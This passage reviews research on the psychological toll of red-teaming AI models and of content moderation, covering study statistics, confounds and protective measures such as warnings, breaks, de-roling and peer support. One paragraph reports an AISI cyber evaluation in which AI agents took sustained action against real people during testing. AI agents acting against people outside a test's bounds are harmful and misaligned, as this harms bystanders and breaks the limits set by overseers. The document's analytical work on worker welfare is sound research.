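A d of 1.08 shows that distress rose fairly consistently across the group, but not necessarily that people became extremely distressed. Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they differed from one person to the next. An average rise of 10 points with a standard deviation of 9.3 gives a d of 1.08, and so does an average rise of 30 points with a standard deviation of 27.8.

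The evidence on self-esteem is weaker. With six scales, a strict correction for multiple tests requires a p value below about 0.008. The changes in distress, negative feelings and awareness of being stereotyped meet that threshold, but the fall in collective self-esteem does not. Kim and colleagues say that individual self-esteem stayed stable while collective self-esteem fell, and suggest that participants may have protected their view of themselves. But individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and the confidence interval for that change includes a fall as large as the one in collective self-esteem. With 20 people, the experiment can't establish that the two changed differently.

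### What the missing control group leaves open

Everyone in the Korean experiment did the same task, so it shows that distress rose during the session but not which part caused it. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 and their frustration at 5.75. Those who were more frustrated also had larger increases in negative feelings, with a correlation of 0.54, although in such a small group the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Spending 45 minutes on a difficult puzzle in front of researchers might have caused some of the same distress.

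Participants also knew what the study was about, and the researchers had warned them about offensive content. Participants answered the same questions twice within about an hour, so some may have guessed that their scores were supposed to rise. Remembering past discrimination could also have upset them, whatever the chatbot wrote.

A comparison group that only read other people's conversations would separate the effects of reading them from the effects of producing them, the distinction behind Pendse and colleagues' idea of interactional labour. Another group could elicit stereotypes about people unlike themselves, to test whether abuse aimed at the tester's own group is worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of attacking stereotypes about one's own group from those of harmful AI content in general.

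In the interviews, one participant said the chatbot's replies were painful because they seemed to express what everyone secretly thought, since its data came from society as a whole. Participants could dismiss other people as individual bigots, but they tended to treat the chatbot as a summary of public opinion. This harm came from reading the replies, and knowing that a machine wrote them is less comforting than it might seem.

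Another participant felt guilty about writing prompts that went against their values and about inventing experiences of discrimination. A third failed in every attack but still felt ashamed of trying to make the model generate claims that people like them were inferior. These accounts support the claim that producing harmful content is itself harmful to red-teamers. But the third participant had also been exposed to some harmful output, including at least one reply that people at regional universities "weren't as sharp". Others were relieved when their attacks failed, because the chatbot's replies had defended them.

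Five of the 20 participants (25%) had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of arguing with them. Others felt that their future might not turn out well, or felt drained and ashamed. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The participants had passed a screening for trauma symptoms, so an unscreened group might do worse. But the researchers also asked applicants about bad experiences with this stereotype, which probably gave them a more sensitive group than usual.

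Distress rose even though fourteen participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. One said that reading the replies had hurt but that succeeding had made them proud, and another was angry at having succeeded so well. Positive feelings stayed about the same while negative ones rose, so asking only whether people enjoyed the session would have missed the change. Anthropic's informal reports that its attackers enjoyed the work have the same limitation.

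Participants answered the second questionnaire straight after the attacks, before the break, when distress was probably near its highest. The team did not measure it again the next day or the next month. They offered information about free counselling for a week, and no one reported lasting distress, but participants had to get in touch to report it. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated sessions could have far more serious effects. That is plausible, but people may also get used to the work, and a study of one session cannot show which happens.

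### The unused therapists at DEF CON

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event thought some outputs might upset people and had therapists on call, but nobody used them. Gillespie and colleagues say the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe, but object that people may need help without asking for it, because of stigma or because they don't know what is available.

The therapists' empty schedule is weak evidence that few volunteers were distressed, because it is not known how likely distressed volunteers were to seek help. If 100 volunteers were distressed and each had a 1% chance of going to a therapist at the event, the probability that none of them went would be about 37% (0.99^100). If each had a 50% chance, the absence of visits would be strong evidence that few people were distressed.

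Probably few of the volunteers who were upset went to the therapists, since they would have had to leave what they were doing at a busy hacker convention and tell a stranger that a chatbot had upset them. Even among the paid red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, who all had access to professional support, only five of nine had used it. The therapists were also available too early to notice longer-lasting problems. Nightmares may begin after people go home, and doctors do not diagnose PTSD until symptoms have lasted more than a month.

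The lack of visits suggests that the event did not cause widespread acute crises. If many volunteers had panicked or broken down in the room, someone would probably have called a therapist. To detect milder or delayed harm, the organisers would have had to contact volunteers afterwards, including those who left early.

### Sick leave at the UK AI Security Institute

On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported in "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society" that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models, had taken leave for mental health reasons or received professional counselling. The Korean journalist Lee Won-ji (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we creating a monster?"), summarised the account of four people with knowledge of the matter. They mentioned intense periods of testing before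 new models came out and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving.

This report is about a different problem from the one in the three studies, where red-teamers were reacting to what a model wrote or to what they had written to obtain it. The explanations given for the strain at AISI are overwork and fear of what AI may do to society. A tester can suffer from either without seeing an abusive sentence. For example, someone who only measures how well a model writes code may work through the night before a release and conclude that the technology is becoming dangerous.

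The report also gives no rate of illness, so "several" employees could be a large or a small share of the staff. It doesn't compare the office with other government offices that have tight deadlines. The four sources may be right about the causes, but people often take sick leave for more than one reason, and colleagues may not know all of them. Exposure to harmful outputs may have contributed in some cases even if nobody mentioned it.

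AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Several teams then worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and safer test designs, and AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. This work probably added to the pressure on staff. The incident may also have distressed them in a different way from overwork or reading a model's output, because a test meant to prevent harm had affected real people.

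These causes should produce different patterns. Strain from overwork should rise before model releases and affect engineers as much as it affects people who read violent or sexual material. Fear about AI should rise after news of new capabilities and may continue during quiet periods at work. Harm from outputs should be most common among people who write or grade disturbing content, and their intrusive thoughts should involve that material. AISI could look for these patterns by comparing sick leave across teams and months, if the groups were large enough that individual employees couldn't be identified.

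## What studies of content moderators show and how far they apply

Content moderators are the workers most similar to red-teamers whom psychologists have studied in any number. Many moderators report symptoms of trauma and depression on questionnaires, but in the one study that also used clinical interviews, the interviewers diagnosed PTSD much less often than expected from the questionnaires. Researchers also disagree about whether the distress comes mainly from the material or from moderators' working conditions. The answer affects how much distress red-teamers should expect, since they see similar material under different conditions.

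### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied two groups in *I've Seen Enough*. They recruited 166 moderators through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators were 28 years old on average, spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material and filled in questionnaires once.

The other group lived around Seattle. It included 19 moderators, who spent 4.7 hours a day on such material, and, for comparison, 26 data labellers and technical-support workers, who did not expect to see any. The moderators and the comparison workers were similar in age, education, income and working hours. All filled in questionnaires and had clinical interviews, and the researchers repeated both three months later.

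| Measure | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interview | 1 person | Nobody |
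| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interview | 3 people | Nobody |
| Past major depression, by interview | No interview | 11 people | 7 people |

"Probable" means that a person scored above a questionnaire's cut-off. Five of the 19 US moderators (26%) did so for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of them. A questionnaire can pick up bad sleep or low mood that has another cause, whereas an interviewer can ask about the cause. The 26% is therefore better read as the share of moderators who need a proper assessment than as the share who have PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues compare it with general-population rates of 0.2% to 8.4%, but those rates estimate how many people have the disorder. The comparable figure from the interviews is one in 19 (5.3%), which is within that range.

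The study's most striking result is the difference in PTSD symptom severity, with a Cohen's d of 1.50. Interviewers rated severity from 0 to 80, and moderators averaged 5.61 while comparison workers averaged 0.04, both well below clinical levels. The d is so large because nearly all the comparison workers scored zero, which leaves very little variation to divide the difference by.

The comparison workers scored zero largely because of how the interview works. Interviewers rate symptoms only in people who have had a traumatic event that meets the DSM-5 definition. All 19 moderators qualified because of the material they reviewed, but the interviewers found a qualifying event in only one comparison worker, although about 17 reported one on the questionnaire. PTSD scores on the questionnaire averaged 16.1 for moderators and 10.4 for comparison workers, a difference that was not significant (d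 of about 0.37).

The evidence on mood disorders is also weak. Gauthier and colleagues describe moderators as eight times as likely to have one, but only three moderators had a mood disorder, and none of the other participants did. If three of the 45 participants had a mood disorder for reasons unrelated to their jobs, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time.

Three months later, interviewers still rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the other group's (4.28 against 0.58). Moderators also reported about 11 intrusive memories of work in the previous two weeks, compared with 4 in the other group. The differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer significant, though a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

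### The missing baseline

Gauthier and colleagues did not assess the moderators before they started the job, so they can't tell how much of the illness came from the work. More than half of the US moderators had suffered major depression at some point, and some of those episodes may have predated the job. People with a history of depression might be drawn to work that protects others, or have fewer jobs to choose from. Either would produce a difference between the groups even if moderating did no harm.

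The study may also understate the harm, because it included only people who were still in the job after at least three months and so missed anyone who had become ill and left. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 African moderators and found significantly more distress among former moderators than among current ones. This suggests that surveys of current staff understate the harm. But the researchers recruited 49 former Meta moderators and no current ones, because they feared that Meta's contractors were watching current staff closely. Some of the gap in distress may therefore reflect differences between Meta and TikTok.

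The three-month follow-up does not make up for the missing baseline, because everyone had already been working for months when it began, and some of the harm may have happened by then.

Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) came closer to a baseline in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, which followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, starting an average of about two months after hiring. Secondary traumatic stress hardly changed over the following year, averaging 21.1 at the start and 21.2 at the end on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout, resilience and satisfaction from helping others worsened slightly. This is the best evidence that moderators can do the job for more than a year without steadily getting worse.

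The result may not hold for other moderators, though. TaskUs screens applicants for traits that predict difficulty in the role, and it offered everyone in the study paid time for a resilience programme. The researchers work for the company and had no comparison group. Only 131 people provided data at the final measurement, and they had started with less secondary traumatic stress (20.2) than the 180 who did not (about 21.8). Among those 131, the average rose by about one point, a small and statistically non-significant increase that does not show in the averages for the whole group.

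A stronger study would assess both new moderators and people starting similar work without distressing material before their first shift, and would follow up with those who quit.

### One survey with several sets of numbers

Pendse and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both cite *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by Ruth Spence and others, but give different figures. Pendse and colleagues report that 93.1% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress, while Gauthier and colleagues report that 53% of 167 moderators had a clinical level of distress.

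Of the 213 moderators who started that survey, mostly in Europe and the UK, 188 completed the questions on distress and 167 reached the end, which explains the different sample sizes. The survey measured distress with the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning. It found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of respondents. Pendse and colleagues' 93.1% is everyone outside the healthy range, including the roughly 40% of respondents who scored below the clinical cut-off but outside that range. The 53% in Gauthier and colleagues' paper is correct, since it is the share above the cut-off.

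*Content moderator coping strategies* is a second analysis of the same 213 people, so its results do not independently confirm the first.

Spence and others recruited respondents to their earlier survey through professional networks and social media, so the response rate is unknown. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) instead surveyed a single entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress. A third scored at a level associated with clinical depression, compared with nearly half in the earlier survey. Distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer the earlier survey, or this company may have been a better employer. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved there from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

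Abdelkadir and colleagues also used the CORE-10 and found moderate-to-severe or severe distress in 55% of their African respondents. They recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have attracted people with grievances. Even so, rates from 24% to 55% on the same questionnaire make it hard to give a single rate for the occupation. The papers may use different cutoff scores for the categories, and the questionnaires may work differently across countries. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) examined 143 studies that tested such measures in related occupations and found serious gaps in testing in the places where much content moderation happens.

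### Exposure, working conditions and coping

If the material itself causes most of the harm, employers should mainly reduce how much of it people see. But if working conditions matter more, two people who see the same material could fare very differently.

In both Spence surveys, distress was higher among moderators who saw distressing content more often. In the earlier survey, those who saw it daily scored 3.35 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. In the survey at the entertainment company, the difference between daily and infrequent exposure was 4.68 points.

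The case that working conditions affect distress rests largely on a second analysis, in which the researchers added questions about whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing material, felt bad about taking breaks and received feedback on how their work helped users. Talking to colleagues was associated with 3.83 points less distress and receiving feedback with 3.08 points less, while feeling bad about breaks was associated with 3.49 points more. The difference for daily exposure fell to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant. The second analysis explained 31.2% of the variation in distress, up from 8.5% in the first.

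Spence and others conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback weaken the link between exposure and distress, but they did not compare the effect of exposure in moderators with and without support, which is needed to show this. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller difference runs from −1.41 to 3.55, so the original difference of 3.35 points is still possible. Distress could itself lead people to withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks. Spence and DeMarco confirmed the link between exposure and distress but did not test whether it disappears after accounting for working conditions.

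Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between the hours moderators spent viewing distressing material each day and either PTSD or depression. But most of the moderators viewed it for about four hours a day or less, possibly because employers limited their exposure. This narrow range makes it hard to tell whether more exposure does more harm. The researchers warn that a stronger relationship might appear at longer hours.

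The evidence that working conditions affect moderators' mental health is also modest. Moderators who thought their employer cared about wellness had less depression, but not less PTSD. None of the work-related measures predicted depression or PTSD three months later.

How moderators thought and coped predicted symptoms more strongly. In both groups, moderators who often had thoughts such as "I'm a loser" had more PTSD and depression, and these thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later. Those who coped by avoidance, such as drinking or giving up, generally did worse too. Spence and DeMarco also found more distress among moderators who relied on avoidance and less among those who tackled problems directly.

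These links are partly circular, because thinking of oneself as a loser is close to being a symptom of depression. The predictions over three months do not solve this problem, because the analyses do not appear to adjust for how ill people were at the start. Someone who is depressed and has negative thoughts at the start is often still depressed three months later.

The interviews by Abdelkadir and colleagues describe pressures that wellness questionnaires can miss, such as expired work permits for moderators who had moved country for the job. The threat of losing the right to stay in a country could plausibly make people ill whatever they review, and the interviews can't show how much distress would remain if the same people had secure contracts and saw the same videos.

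Exposure and working conditions probably both matter, but the studies are too weak to show which matters more. An experiment could help by varying the number of images and the feedback people receive, though it could not reproduce months of work. *No evidence of protection* (2026) used a simulation of moderation, with graphic images and 202 online workers, to test whether imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen helped, and found no benefit.

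### Comparing the two jobs

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure, pressure from employers and poor support could put red-teamers at risk too, although they did not study red-teamers. The table shows how each difference between the two jobs should change a red-teamer's risk compared with a moderator's.

| Feature of red-teaming | Likely effect on risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
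| More text, less video | Lower | Moderate |
| Invented victims | Lower | Low |
| Shorter exposure | Slightly lower or none | Low |
| More control over content | Lower for testers who have it | Moderate for depression, low for PTSD |
| Writing part of the harmful content | Higher | Low |
| Pay | Depends on the employer | Low |
| Less support from colleagues and less feedback | Higher | Moderate |

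Text may be less distressing than video because it leaves out the faces and screams that make videos hard to forget. People in the virtual Milgram experiment reacted less to a victim who answered only in text. The studies of moderators can't confirm this advantage because they don't separate people who read from people who watch. Some readers may also picture what they read in detail. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, moderators who tended to think in images had more severe PTSD symptoms, although this did not hold in the US group. Testers of image, video or voice models don't get any protection that text might offer.

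**Real or invented victims.** Gauthier and colleagues attribute moderators' trauma partly to social fear learning, in which people learn to fear something by watching it hurt someone else. A red-teamer who knows that no one was hurt may learn less fear. Moderators who have reviewed child abuse describe intrusive images set off by seeing children, and a convincing fake might leave the same kind of memory. Gonzalez and Matias note that people who review AI output may not know that a machine generated it. Red-teamers usually do know, because they prompted the model themselves, but no study has compared reactions to the same image with and without that knowledge.

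Red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey spent less time with harmful content than the other respondents. This is little reassurance, because the international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study averaged only three hours a day with distressing material and still reported many symptoms.

**Control over content.** Moderators have to review whatever arrives in their queue. Gonzalez and Matias report that moderators on one platform must review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, and that many African moderators cannot skip a video that is too graphic. Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, relate this to the demand-control model, a theory from occupational psychology that demanding work does more harm when workers have little say over it. Research in other occupations supports the theory for depression, but there is less reason to expect that control prevents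 intrusive memories. A red-teamer who can choose the topic and stop for the day should be better off than a moderator, but one who is assigned a list of abuse topics has much less control and must also keep trying until the model produces something harmful.

**Authorship.** Moderators do not write what they review, so studies of them cannot show how writing harmful material affects a person. Gauthier and colleagues found that negative thoughts about oneself were among the strongest predictors of symptoms, and some red-teamers say that being good at inventing abuse makes them think less of themselves. If that guilt turns into a lasting belief that they are bad people, it could contribute to depression. This is only a hypothesis, since the negative thoughts may result from depression and nobody has given red-teamers the same questionnaire.

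**Pay.** Most of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while more than half of the US ones earned at least $90,000. Their rates of probable PTSD were almost identical, but this is weak evidence that pay makes no difference. The US rate comes from only 19 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 49%, and the groups also differed in country, hours and employer. African moderators blame low pay for some of their distress. Red-teamers range from salaried engineers to unpaid volunteers, so pay could raise or lower their risk depending on whom they work for.

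Nearly all of the US moderators worked in teams, as did about half of the international ones, but crowdworkers and outside experts may test a model alone. In *Content moderator coping strategies*, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but talking to people outside work made no measurable difference, perhaps because they told outsiders less. Among Gauthier and colleagues' international moderators, those who had discussed the job with fewer people had more symptoms. These findings do not prove that conversation protects anyone, since distressed people may also talk less, but they are a reason for concern about red-teamers who work alone under an NDA, especially if they never learn whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

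## Screening, exposure limits and psychological support for red-teamers

Red-teamers who work alone depend on protections set up before they start. These can include a warning in the job advert, a limit on hours, a filter on the screen and a counsellor to call afterwards. Most of these measures come from content moderation, acting or trauma medicine, and hardly anyone has tested them on red-teamers.

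### Telling people what the work involves

Risk disclosure means telling people, before they accept a task, what harmful material they may encounter. It matters most for crowdworkers, who often work in isolation and lack the counselling and training that an employer might offer. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues met individually with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who design tasks for them and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. Each participant spent about an hour discussing mock-ups of warnings and filters and suggesting changes.

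Some platforms already have basic tools for this. On Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, a task designer can mark a task as sensitive and add keywords. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, lets designers limit a task to adults who have qualified for adult content. But the designer usually decides what counts as sensitive, and the designers in the study disagreed. One thought it meant private information about workers, while another used Netflix's warnings as a guide. A task with no warning had upset one worker, who supposed that its designer hadn't considered it sensitive.

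Workers wanted specific warnings, but several designers feared these would put people off. A platform executive suggested giving odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of harmful content. This could work for data labelling, where the platform can count what is in the queue. It would be of very little use to a red-teamer, who keeps trying until harmful content appears. A warning for red-teaming would be more useful if it named the topics, the persona to adopt and whether the output will be text, pictures or sound.

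The design sessions show what people want from warnings but did not test whether warnings protect anyone. Qian and colleagues mention research on social media in which some warnings made people more anxious before they saw the content, especially those who had experienced trauma. A detailed warning could therefore upset some of the testers it is meant to help. It would still let them turn the work down, which is a good reason to give one even if it doesn't help those who accept.

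### Consent, opt-outs and choice of topic

Kim and colleagues, who ran the South Korean experiment, asked for consent more than once. Their recruitment notice mentioned offensive content. At the start of the session, they explained the risks aloud and asked participants to confirm that they still wanted to take part. Anyone could pause or stop without giving a reason and still receive full pay.

Full pay matters because people who lose money by stopping are under pressure to continue. Several of the crowdworkers who spoke to Qian and colleagues wanted at least partial payment for tasks they abandoned because of the content. They also worried that stopping would count against them on the platform. One task designer found partial payment reasonable because unfinished work still provided useful data.

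People also agree to this work without knowing how it will affect them. One crowdworker discovered that they could not bear to see people injured only when a task showed them a violent fight. Others had grown used to harmful material, so they might no longer notice its effect on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing new employees AI-generated examples of each type of content they will handle. These employees have already accepted the job, but the examples could help them ask for a different assignment before the work begins.

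Filters that hide certain topics let workers opt out of a topic once instead of deciding task by task. Some crowdworkers wanted them, but others preferred to judge each task by its warning because a filter might cost them income. One designer expected most workers to switch a filter on and feared running short of participants. In a company, testers who avoid a topic leave it to their colleagues. In the study of Chinese testers by Ren and colleagues, one interviewee said that managers reassigned men who were uncomfortable testing pornographic content, or the men left. Managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit, and women gradually took over all of this work. The total amount of pornographic material stayed the same, so the men's objections shifted their exposure to the women.

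An opt-out protects a team as a whole only if the employer also reduces the amount of testing or shares it among people willing to do it. Employers would also need to check who never opts out, because some of those testers may be coping well while others may be afraid of losing their jobs.

### Does trauma screening work?

Kim and colleagues also tried to identify people whom the session might harm. They used a Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale, a questionnaire about symptoms that follow a stressful event, and excluded anyone who reported a symptom in its hyperarousal section. In their version, this section included poor sleep, emotional numbness, feeling detached from reality and constant watchfulness. The researchers excluded seven of the 117 people who had expressed interest and told them where to find counselling.

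Nobody knows how those seven would have reacted, and they might all have been fine. Five of the 20 participants had worrying reactions despite passing the screening, and the study had no unscreened group for comparison. The TaskUs study of moderators also lacked one, because it followed only people who had passed the company's own screening.

Before using a questionnaire to screen applicants, an employer would need to know how many people it would wrongly reject and how many it would miss. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 applicants would react badly to the work, and that the questionnaire identifies six of them but also flags 18 of the 90 who would cope. The employer would turn away 24 people, three-quarters of whom would have been fine, and still hire four who would be harmed. That might be acceptable if the harm is severe and the people turned away lose little, as in a short paid study,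 but it is harder to justify for a permanent job.

Screening also gives applicants a reason to hide their symptoms. The seven people excluded in South Korea were 6% of those interested, which seems low given that one symptom was enough to exclude someone. Most applicants may have been well, or some may not have reported their symptoms. Applicants would have more reason to hide symptoms if a salary were at stake. Someone who hides a history of trauma to get the job may also be reluctant to ask for help later, because doing so could reveal that history.

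Screening may exclude some people who are especially good at the work. A tester who has been stalked may notice that a chatbot's answer would help a stalker when a colleague would miss it. People who have had trauma symptoms will not necessarily relapse, and a rule based on a single symptom treats a few nights of poor sleep much like a serious illness. In the United States, disability law also bars employers from asking about applicants' psychiatric history before making a job offer.

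One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering other assignments. Workers would have less reason to lie on a questionnaire used this way, because they could answer honestly and be given different tasks instead of losing the job. The employer could also repeat the questions every few months and compare the answers with what each person had been testing, which would begin to show whether early answers predict later harm.

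### Time limits, breaks and rotation

Kim and colleagues limited red-teaming to a single 45-minute block. The red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey typically worked for twice as long at a stretch. The main evidence for a limit is the link between long exposure and poor sleep in that survey, but most of the respondents were moderators or labellers rather than red-teamers. No study has compared red-teaming sessions of different lengths, so there is no good basis for choosing 45 minutes over 30 or 90.

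Mihalache and Szostak, who write about the design of moderators' software, recommend automatic break reminders based on how long someone has been working or how severe the material is, because people concentrating on a difficult task may not notice that they are upset. Drawing on research in other occupations, they say that emotionally demanding work may require breaks of 20 minutes or more, while short, frequent breaks suit repetitive work. Red-teaming is probably closer to emotionally demanding work. Mihalache and Szostak also want workers to be able to adjust the timing of the reminders, since interruptions they can't control may annoy them.

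Breaks help little if the workload stays the same. Some people in Zhang and colleagues' study felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured time or volume. A red-teamer said their team limited the number of testing sessions each week but was "always overbooked". An employer that shortens sessions without lowering its targets may push testers to work faster or skip their breaks.

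Researchers with training in counselling psychology also watched the South Korean participants for signs of distress and could end a session. This was manageable with 20 people, but Kim and colleagues doubt that it would work on an industrial scale. They suggest building some of the monitoring into testers' software. Employers would need to tell testers which people could see the results, because a manager could take signs of distress to mean that someone is unfit for the job.

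A cheaper suggestion from the same team is to count safe replies as achievements, since some participants felt relieved when the chatbot defended people like them. Recording these replies would give testers something positive to find and developers examples to train on. Nobody has tested whether this practice reduces distress.

Pendse and colleagues recommend varying what each person tests. They take the idea from research on social workers, for whom a varied caseload is thought to protect against compassion fatigue. A red-teamer might spend one week on self-harm and the next on privacy leaks. The drawback is a loss of expertise, since someone who has spent months learning how extremists talk is hard to replace. To limit this, a team could train two or three people in each difficult topic and have them take turns.

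### Prepared prompts

Testers who work from a prepared list of prompts don't have to invent abuse themselves, which is why the red-teamer mentioned earlier found the list reassuring. If the guilt comes from writing harmful material, a list should help more than a shorter shift. But testers still have to read the replies, and whoever wrote the list had to imagine the abuse.

Kim and colleagues offered their participants templates, which are outlines of attacks to fill in. Most participants kept the templates open throughout the session but added discrimination they had experienced or witnessed. Participants' distress still rose. They could use the templates to learn how to attack the chatbot, but they still drew on their own lives, which was the painful part. Complete prompts might have been easier on them, but would probably have missed the subtle prejudice that the researchers had recruited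 them to find.

### Why image tools do little for text

Moderators' software can blur a picture, turn it grey, cover faces, slow down a video or mute the sound. These changes make the material less vivid but leave enough detail to classify it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, users rated speed controls for video and audio the most useful tool, at 4.1 out of 5. People who worked for longer without a break tended to find blurring (correlation 0.34) and covered faces (0.48) more useful.

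Many respondents did not use the tools they had. Of the 67, 24 never used the option to turn off video and 19 never used the option to turn off audio. One interviewee looked at images unfiltered because they needed the context, while another depended on a black-and-white filter. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that greyscale makes images easier to bear without impairing moderators' judgement, whereas heavy blurring can make risks harder to assess. According to Mihalache and Szostak, people will find filters frustrating and stop using them unless they are optional and fast.

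Eight of the nine red-teamers in the survey worked with text, for which filters such as blurring do little. A tester can still recognise a wounded person in a blurred photograph, but blurring a sentence either leaves it readable or makes it useless. The details that upset a tester may also be the ones that need grading. To judge whether a chatbot has encouraged suicide, for example, the tester has to read exactly what it said. Six of the nine also worked with images, so the filters could help with part of their job.

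Software could hide a reply until the tester is ready to read it, or use a language model to summarise it. A summary might be enough for sorting replies by topic, but it would be less suitable for a final judgement because it could leave out the threat or coded insult that made the reply harmful. Both tools would be sensible to try, but there is no evidence yet that they protect testers.

Some advice relies on an imagined barrier instead of a filter. Gavin Rees, whose guidance for journalists Pendse and colleagues cite, suggests imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen or imagining putting on a raincoat. The simulation of moderation described earlier found no benefit from imagining the glass. The simulation used graphic images, so the technique might work differently with text, but employers currently have no good reason to rely on it.

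### Leaving the role

De-roling is a set of deliberate steps, borrowed from acting, that a person takes to leave a role and return to their own identity. Pendse and colleagues distinguish it from debriefing, in which people talk with others about what playing the role was like. Actors may de-role by moving to another room or by thinking of the character as a separate person who has lent them certain traits. A red-teamer who has played a trafficker could think of the trafficker as someone they work alongside, and attribute the cruelty in the prompts to that character.

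Many testers work from home and can't go to another room. Pendse and colleagues suggest using a separate computer profile, username and chat application for red-teaming, and logging out of them at the end of the session, much as an actor takes off a costume. This costs almost nothing and may reduce the chance that a disturbing output appears while the tester is doing something else.

The evidence for de-roling comes from acting teachers and performers rather than from trials with red-teamers. De-roling also assumes that the persona causes the distress. A tester who is ashamed of having thought of a clever way to torment a child may not be comforted by attributing the idea to a persona. Testers who play a grieving or suicidal user may have drawn on their own experience, which is harder to attribute to a persona.

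In a debriefing, red-teamers would discuss how it felt to find a flaw as well as how they found it. Hearing that others also feel guilty or disgusted is meant to keep them from taking these feelings as a sign of bad character. The South Korean researchers did something similar after the participants had rested. They explained the purpose of the study, described discomfort as a normal reaction and presented the prejudice as a problem with society, not with the participants. They did not repeat the questionnaires afterwards, so they could not tell whether the conversation or the breathing exercise before it had lowered anyone's distress.

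Clinicians also use the word "debriefing" for a single session, held soon after a disaster, in which survivors go over what happened. Trials found that these sessions did not prevent PTSD, and some treatment guidelines advise against them. A team's conversation about its work is different, but the trials are a reason not to make people retell upsetting outputs in detail. Employers could keep team debriefings voluntary and focus them on how people are doing.

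### Talking to colleagues

Peer support has somewhat better evidence, although it comes from the survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues learned in group therapy that many coworkers were having similar experiences. Another interviewee went for walks with coworkers to check how they were doing. A third compared seeking support from family at home to exposing them to second-hand smoke.

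Crowdworkers and outside testers may have no colleagues to talk to. Pendse and colleagues propose support groups for red-teamers from several companies and paying current and former testers to support others. They also imagine a professional body, similar to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could bargain for paid time to de-role and help contractors obtain health insurance. Confidentiality agreements may limit what red-teamers could say to each other, though they could probably discuss their sleep or guilt without revealing how they broke a model.

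### Who uses counselling

All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had access to professional support, such as therapy. Forty-eight of them (72%) had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers (56%) had. With so few red-teamers, their true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 81%, compared with 60% to 81% for the whole sample. Red-teamers may therefore use support much less than others or just as often.

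The 67 respondents include the nine red-teamers. Of the other 58, 43 (74%) had used support. A random group of nine from the whole sample would include five or fewer people who had used support about 22% of the time, so the survey is weak evidence that red-teamers avoid counselling.

The interviews suggest some reasons why workers might not use counselling. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to go. Zhang and colleagues think use may also be low because the job is new and many people did not yet do it full-time. Some moderators worried that they would traumatise the counsellor or that their employer would find out what they had said. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' study thought the sessions were a waste because they could not discuss problems outside work. Pendse and colleagues recommend journaling and other exercises for people who don't want to describe what they have seen.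 Survey respondents rated journaling as highly as professional support, at 3.9 out of 5, and disconnecting from work slightly higher, at 4.1.

Uptake is also weak evidence of whether counselling works. Pendse and colleagues cite an analysis in which moderators who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed than those who did not. People usually seek help because they feel bad, so those who used the services may have started out more distressed, and counselling could have helped them a good deal while only bringing them level with the others. Researchers could find out more by measuring distress before and after counselling, or by randomly offering some testers an appointment immediately and others a month later.

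### Tetris and intrusive memories

Among these measures, the best experimental evidence is for a treatment for intrusive memories, which are unwanted and often visual, and return without warning. The treatment uses Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling blocks to fit them together. The idea is that turning shapes in the mind uses the same limited capacity for mental imagery as remembering a scene. Someone who recalls the scene and then does a demanding visual task may store the memory again in a weaker form.

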